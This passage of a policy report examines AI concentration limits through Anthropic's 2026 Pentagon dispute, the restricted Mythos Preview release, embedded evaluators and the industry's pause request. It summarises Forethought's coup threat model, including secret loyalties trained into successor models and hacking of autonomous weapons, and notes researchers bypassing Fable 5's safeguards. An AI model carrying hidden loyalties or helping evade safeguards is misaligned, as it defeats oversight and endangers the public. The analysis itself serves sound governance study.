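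The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law.

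The two rulings can stand together because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. The government made this argument in a September filing, which MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) summarises. Under the rulings, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for their other business, but not for Pentagon work. But the rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts. Lin saw a thin record that the government assembled after announcing its decision, while the majority in Washington saw enough evidence to defer to the Pentagon.

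On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. That forecast is based on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that the elected president, who commands the armed forces, should decide how they use AI, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. A private developer that can forbid a lawful military use holds part of a power that belongs to the public, which is close to the danger that a concentration limit is supposed to prevent. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would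 have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction, an arrangement that would be alarming in the middle of a battle.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank for which Thayer was writing, supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that takes on critical work and keeps control over how the military lawfully uses it.

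Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could have bought something else, as its lawyer told the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. On this view, the restrictions were contract terms that a customer can reject, and the label was a punishment for proposing them.

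The security argument for the label is weaker than the argument about authority. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what the military asks it. The government didn't rebut this evidence, and its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. That worry has some basis, because testing might well miss something a developer had hidden deliberately. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. The government was left with its distrust of Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public statements and conduct in the negotiations.

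The government's actions were also inconsistent. It called Anthropic a threat days after threatening to declare it essential, and it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the appeals court's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The technology trade association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of uncertainty for other contractors. CCIA has an interest in the case because its members include Amazon and Google, which both own part of Anthropic. But the worry seems right to the extent that a supplier can now lose all its Pentagon work, including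 work through other contractors, over a disagreement about terms.

### How much force a customer has

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. Most of the threatened loss would therefore have come from other customers, especially contractors forced to choose between Anthropic and the military.

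An agency trying to enforce a concentration limit through purchasing will hardly trouble a hyperscaler if it withholds only its own money. Microsoft's revenue is now running at roughly $360 billion a year, so losing a contract the size of Anthropic's would cost it about 0.03 percent of that. A government gets real leverage by restricting its suppliers' other business, as Hegseth tried to do. Lin ruled that no law authorised this. Congress could pass a law allowing it for companies above a limit, but every official who administered that law would then have the power that Hegseth tried to use in February.

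A threshold fixed in advance would restrain that official as well as the company. None of the government's four measures depended on anything measurable. Under a rule that allowed such sanctions only against companies with more than, say, 25 percent of the country's computing power, the Pentagon could still have declined to buy Claude, but it couldn't have threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else. Even counting rented chips, Anthropic had only about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

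### What happens when one supplier refuses

The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. If Claude had been the only adequate model, the military would have had to accept those terms, do without the model, or compel the company by law. Instead, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By September, officials planned to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the large military software contractor Palantir, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir had used Claude in a product it sells to the Pentagon, so Sankar was well placed to know, but he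 also had a reason to reassure the customer.

The Pentagon still took about seven months to stop using Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's. An agency that had written portability and exit terms into its contracts and practised using them might have needed a few weeks.

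The same ease of replacement weakens refusal as a check on the state. Suppose each developer has a 50 percent chance of refusing any request, proper or improper, independently of the others. With one supplier, the government fails to get what it wants half the time. With three, it fails only if all three refuse, which happens one time in eight. A purchasing rule therefore can't make proper requests more likely to be met without doing the same for improper ones.

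Anthropic's refusal resembles that of Colonel Kim in Seoul, who held up the army's helicopters for 40 minutes, but Kim could enforce his refusal because he controlled the airspace. Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known if the military ignored them. These facts undermine the government's fear of sabotage, but they also show how little a contract term restrains a state that chooses to break it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the Pentagon still expanded its work with both companies.

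State power is also a form of concentration, and counting suppliers doesn't measure it. If an agency that buys equally from four developers drops one, its concentration index rises from 2,500 to 3,333. Neither figure reflects the power of a government that can use all of those models, can punish a developer that objects, and has threatened to compel one. An agency could meet every purchasing limit in this section and still be the most powerful user of AI in the country.

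A cap on each supplier's share would slow such a government slightly. With four equal suppliers and a cap of 30 percent, an agency that excluded one could give the other three only 90 percent of its work and would have to find another supplier for the rest. Some of this search for new suppliers may happen without a cap. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors began calling small defence start-ups after the break. That is good for competition, but a start-up that gets most of its revenue from the Pentagon would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

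Restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be much stronger in legislation than in one company's terms of service. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and it would address the objection that unelected executives were making the rules. Enforcing it would require a court or inspector with access to the military's records, since suppliers can't see how the military uses their models. Until Congress passes such a law, "all lawful uses" includes anything existing law doesn't prohibit, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance.

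### Barring Chinese models from federal work

Congress may soon consider narrowing the pool of suppliers for a different reason. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a ban on using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor in their report as American companies that use such models. They call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend building up American open models.

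The chairs have a reasonable point about timing. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove one American model from its own systems, even though the developer offered to help. Removing several Chinese models from thousands of contractors would take longer, so a government that expects to ban them should do it early. A ban on a category of models, announced in advance, is also fairer than a label a minister applies to one company during a dispute.

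But open-weight models are the most portable. An agency can run a downloaded model on any cloud or on its own computers, and the developer can't raise the price, withdraw the model or cut off access. In the example with three developers on one cloud, adding an open model on the agency's own machines would fix the dependence at both layers. American open models could do this too, if they were good enough, so the order of the chairs' recommendations matters. If the ban came first, contractors would have fewer alternatives to the large American developers until the replacements arrived.

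The developer of an open model can't refuse a customer either, since it has no contract to end and no way of learning what the customer does with the model. This is an advantage for a buyer that worries about dependence, but it also means the government would not face even the seven months of inconvenience that Anthropic's refusal caused. A ban on Chinese models would push federal work back towards companies that can refuse, though the government they might need to refuse has power over all of them.

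## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability lead that market shares did not show

On 7 April 2026, four weeks after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in such software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

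The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic also released the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, but only to Glasswing members. The public therefore gained most of the model's abilities in June, but not the hacking ability that had caused the alarm. In October, Anthropic widened access to that ability by opening three levels of access to security professionals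 who apply and qualify.

### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

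Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is over the trend, not over its nearest competitor, GPT-5.5. Setting aside release dates, the two models are about four months of ordinary progress apart. Their ranges overlap, though Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

Some outsiders had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing members had a stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the stronger version, which succeeded in three out of ten attempts at a simulated network attack that every other model had failed each time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a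 step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

It is unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on older models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

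Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model didn't break the trend, after accounting for its size and the time since earlier models, but that it crossed a level at which hacking ability becomes frightening. For a concentration limit, the lead matters more than the trend, since a whole industry can cross a dangerous level together without any one company gaining power over the rest.

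### What a limit on size would have registered

A limit on market share would not have detected Anthropic's lead in April, because the company wasn't selling the model on the open market. A revenue cap would have been more likely to bind after the exclusive period than during it. Anthropic gave away much of the model's use while access was most exclusive, and it could earn money from the general public only after 9 June, when it had shared most of the model's abilities.

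Anthropic had only about 6 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so shares of computing power would have pointed to other companies. A cap low enough to catch Anthropic, say 5 percent, would also have caught all five hyperscalers. A training-compute threshold would probably have put Mythos Preview in the same class as its competitors' best models without showing which was ahead. *Behold Mythos!* lists size, architecture and training methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about the June models.

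All these measures count what a company owns, rents or sells. A lead in one unreleased system depends on how well the company has used its chips, and only testing the system can reveal it.

Investigations are also slow compared with model releases. The European Commission's cloud investigations took nearly 13 months. At that pace, an investigation of Mythos Preview that began on 7 April 2026 would end in late April 2027, but Anthropic replaced the model with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and was offering Mythos 5.1 by October. Even the Digital Markets Act's quick procedure, which takes about nine weeks, would have finished around the time Fable 5 came out, and the duties would have applied six months later.

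This comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the two clouds had already led their market for years and another year made less difference. But it suggests that a limit on capability leads can't depend on designating a company after it gets ahead. The duties would have to be in place for every frontier developer beforehand, so that they take effect the day someone measures a lead.

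### Exclusive access inside one organisation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a lead larger than a few months in hacking could threaten democracy. It argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, take over a country. Much of the danger comes from exclusive access. If everybody had the same AI systems, different groups could keep one another in check, but a small group with far better systems than anyone else could out-plan, out-persuade or out-hack its opponents.

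Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers may fall, because training costs keep rising, because the first developer to use AI to improve AI could pull far ahead, or because a government merges the developers into one project for security. Access may also narrow inside each developer. Many employees can now use the newest models months before the public can, often with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict them to fewer staff, and once AI does the research, most researchers will no longer need access. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security.

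This second kind of narrowing doesn't trigger a limit on a company's size. Suppose two developers each have 10 percent of the world's computing power. At one, 3,000 employees can use the best model, and colleagues review the usage logs. At the other, only the chief executive and four deputies can use it, and there are no logs. The second company is far more dangerous, but the two count the same in any index of market concentration.

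Delays between internal use and release also matter more as progress speeds up. Someone who gets a model two months early is two months ahead at the ordinary pace of progress. At twice that pace, the same delay equals four months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it equals 20 months.

In Forethought's hacking scenario, an army replaces many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons that share software, partly because one developer's AI designed most of them. A group with exclusive access to a superior hacking system finds flaws in many of these weapons at once, disables some and takes control of the others. The group doesn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

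This requires far more military automation than exists today and, according to Forethought, AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. Mythos Preview doesn't fit Forethought's description, because about 50 outside organisations had access to it and the best human hackers could still match it. The earlier period, when only Anthropic's own staff could use the model, is closer to that description, but the public knows much less about it.

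### Sharing, rules and audits

Forethought first proposes sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties, some more widely than others. It recommends that the public normally have access to strategic capabilities, but that military research capabilities stay restricted and be overseen by more than one branch of government. Employees and auditors should both have access to the systems that do AI research, so that nobody can use them to plant something the others can't detect. Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who defend critical systems, which is close to what Anthropic did a year later.

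Forethought adds the condition that several parties should monitor how defenders use hacking tools, because someone looking for flaws to fix can secretly keep one to exploit. Anthropic keeps records of all use of Mythos 5 for 30 days and can check them for misuse. This lets Anthropic monitor its partners, but they have no comparable way to monitor Anthropic.

The second remedy is a set of rules on what AI systems may do, written into the documents that developers train them to follow and into contracts with governments. For example, the systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security. Forethought acknowledges that the authorities may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and that a plot spread over hundreds of sessions can look like ordinary lobbying in each one. Very cautious rules would also make the systems less useful, which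 gives a power-seeking leader a respectable reason to drop the rules. The Pentagon dispute showed that a developer may also be unable to tell whether a government is keeping to its contract.

Audits for hidden loyalties address a different risk. A chief executive could have a company's internal AI train the next model to secretly serve the executive, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them ran an army's weapons. An audit at the point of sale might come several generations too late. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors to examine the model's internals, training data and code during development. A simpler precaution is to compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, store copies of the fingerprint in several places and check the model against them later. This catches tampering after training, but not a loyalty the model already had.

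Audits also depend on the first remedy. If a developer's AI is far better than the auditors' tools, it may be able to hide things from the auditors.

Forethought accepts that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could also cancel many of the precautions. But it argues that some, such as contract terms and government oversight, can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second point is plausible but hard to test.

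### What a regulator would have to measure

Forethought's argument and the Mythos case together suggest five measurements that the limits in earlier sections leave out.

| Measurement | Who has the data today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and released models | Developers, and evaluators they admit | Developers decide whom to admit |
| Lead over competitors, in months | Public testers, for released models only | No regular common test of unreleased models |
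| Computing power spent on AI research | Developers; cloud companies know only what they rent out | Commercial secrecy |
| Who may direct the strongest systems | Developers, and governments for their own use | Access records are internal |
| Who can stop those systems | Developers, cloud companies and governments | Often unclear until somebody tries |

The gap between internal and released models varies by skill, so each skill needs a separate figure. After 9 June the gap had nearly closed for programming but remained wide for hacking, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent for collecting this data by giving the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was looking for signs that AI agents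 might act against their developers' wishes, but evaluators could use the same access to compare internal and public models.

A lead in months can come from dividing the gap in test scores by the normal rate of progress:

lead in months = (leader's score − competitor's score) / points gained per month on trend

If the leader scores 160, its closest competitor scores 154, and scores normally rise by 1.5 points a month, the lead is four months. Suppose a law required any developer with a lead of more than six months in hacking to share the system with defenders and two public bodies. Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months, and it measures the lead over the trend rather than over the closest competitor, so a regulator would have needed better data to decide whether the law applied. It would also need data on every developer's unreleased models, because a company that looks four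 months ahead in public may be level with a competitor that hasn't announced anything.

A developer can change how much computing power it spends on research without growing. If a developer with 1.2 million H100-equivalents raises the share it spends on research from 30 to 60 percent, its research capacity doubles from 360,000 to 720,000 H100-equivalents, but its share of the world's computing power stays the same. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so a regulator would probably have to demand the figures by law.

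Outsiders cannot estimate who is allowed to direct the strongest systems the way Epoch AI estimates numbers of chips. A regulator would need a list of the people with access, the limits on each person's access and, most importantly, the exceptions for senior executives. Evaluators with the same access as an employee could check some of this at a company. An inspector or a legislative committee with the right clearances could do the same for a government's own systems. Forethought wants legislators from all major parties to receive this kind of information.

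### Who stopped Fable 5

One of the five measurements had an unplanned test on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government forbade all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

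Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report helped prompt the order even though the company had an interest in Fable 5 as an investor in Anthropic, a supplier of its chips and a Glasswing partner. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier.

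Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

The American executive can therefore stop a frontier model within hours, far faster than the Commission could designate a cloud, because it doesn't first have to prove anything in public. But the order was poorly suited to the danger Forethought describes, because it covered foreigners, and nothing Anthropic published suggests that its American staff had to stop using the models. For nearly three weeks, the order probably widened the gap between insiders and everyone else.

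### What the embedded evaluators may publish

The best source for most of the missing data is a team from METR that now has access to Anthropic's systems much like an employee's, as Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

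In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first major results show how much these limits matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which is close to the feedback loop that could turn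 a small lead into a large one.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, since publishing the details might make the whole industry move faster, but a company trying to protect its lead would also redact this evidence.

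In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If a law had set a threshold at 2, readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below it, when the company was almost at it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

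In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't ask those supervisors to leave.

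Gyges is right about authority. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with the November reports, which contradicted Anthropic's public emphasis and disclosed how much had been redacted. METR is already useful as a source of measurements, but it can't impose the consequences that a concentration limit needs. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and require that unredacted findings go to a regulator in confidence. This would keep the details from competitors without letting the developer decide what the state may know.

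### Caution, or a private company choosing who gets access

On the day of the April announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. There is a strong case for giving defenders a head start, because attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to fix all of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program" and urges governments to treat such models as a national security risk. Epoch AI examined whether the fears were exaggerated and concluded that if these abilities were widely released, everyone would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

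The argument against this arrangement is that nobody outside Anthropic had a formal say in it. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) calls the project a departure from how companies had previously released frontier models. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model for themselves, and suspected hype. The launch partners were mostly very large American companies, and several, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have invested in Anthropic. A hospital in Portugal or a small competitor in cloud software had to hope that one of the partners would fix the programs it relied on. The safeguards on Fable 5 raise a similar question because they also block attempts to train competing models on its answers, which may keep dangerous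 skills from spreading but also protects Anthropic's position.

On the evidence so far, withholding the model in April was the right decision. Epoch AI's review supports the main claim about exploits, and Anthropic released most of the model's abilities within nine weeks, which a company hoarding power would not do. But the outcome depended on Anthropic's judgement, and another developer with the same lead could have told nobody about it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

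Arrangements since then have been less formal. Under an executive order from June, developers may voluntarily give the US government a new model up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't quite the process the company thought best. So for up to a month, the only people with a new frontier model could be its developer and officials of one branch of government, the two groups Forethought worries about most. Giving the legislature's own experts access on the same day would take little extra effort and would include people who answer to neither group.

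## The AI companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption, and whether fewer developers would be safer

Forethought wants several groups to hold comparable AI systems so that they can check one another. In 2026, however, the heads of the leading AI companies warned that competition was pushing AI forward faster than anyone could make it safe, which would count against having several rival developers. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together.

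Their argument is also the main objection to a concentration limit. A limit keeps more strong developers in existence, which may mean a faster race, less care, and more places from which somebody can steal or misuse a model. If there were only a few companies, they might at least be able to agree to stop.

### From an essay to a White House accord

Anthropic wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successor) that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It saw little point in stopping alone, because that would only change which company was in front.

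By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the U.S. government to back an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people in the field see a need to slow down, but no company can risk going first.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development and independent auditors for AI companies. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

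Acting on that agreement was legally risky, so AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are consistent if a company really can't stop alone, since either regulation or an agreement would make its competitors stop too. But both would also suit a company that wanted less competition.

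Some senators were more sympathetic, and had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency laws without protecting the leading companies from competition. States can bring their own antitrust cases, so a federal promise not to sue would not have protected the companies from state lawsuits.

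On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies would maintain internal controls, have an outside auditor test them, and set up a board committee to review the results. They were already doing some of this (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

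The companies had asked for help in slowing down, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as a plan to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord would have little content as a concentration limit, because it has the beginnings of a decision-maker in Trump's committee but no measured quantity, threshold or penalty.

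In a second essay, Amodei has since made the more specific proposal of a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, a version of which Anthropic already applies to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A speed limit wouldn't reduce anyone's lead, and a developer four months ahead may well stay four months ahead if every developer has to obey the same limit. But it could stop the feedback loop that might turn four months into four years, which would address one of the reasons for a concentration limit without redistributing anything. Congress would have to pass it, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

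### What the companies may already agree on

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint decision to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

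Felstead tests this against a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
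- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a pact with one another, a court might condemn it outright.

OpenAI took the first course in September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses joint safety testing and information sharing. These should be easier to defend than a pause because they don't limit output by themselves.

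The features that make a pact credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Safety is not a reliable defence either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders, but a company that guessed wrong could owe three times the damage it caused.

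A lawsuit soon followed. On 21 September the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported its claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers. On Felstead's account of the law, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and public statements by four executives that AI should slow down wouldn't be enough.

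An earlier Lawfare article suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a particular plan before the companies carry it out. One expert warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously, so it is hard to tell whether any advise AI companies.

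Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Supervised talks could work without a pact. An official could attend, the agenda could cover only hazards and test results, and smaller developers could take part. After hearing about a dangerous capability, each company would decide alone whether to pause. This would be legally safer but wouldn't help a company that was afraid to pause first.

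Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop when their models reach set capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Likewise, if Congress set a concentration limit, the companies would not need an antitrust exemption to comply with it.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), use a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make developers careless:

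1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum of *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Safety costs speed, so the team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' "enmity". At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster.

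Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which is worth more to it the higher the enmity. But in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, its AI is now a little more dangerous. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (n × e)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then depends on its lead over the team in second place:

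s = lead / e

Again, the maximum is 1. If the leader were any more careful than this, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

With a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability (average) |
|---|---|---|
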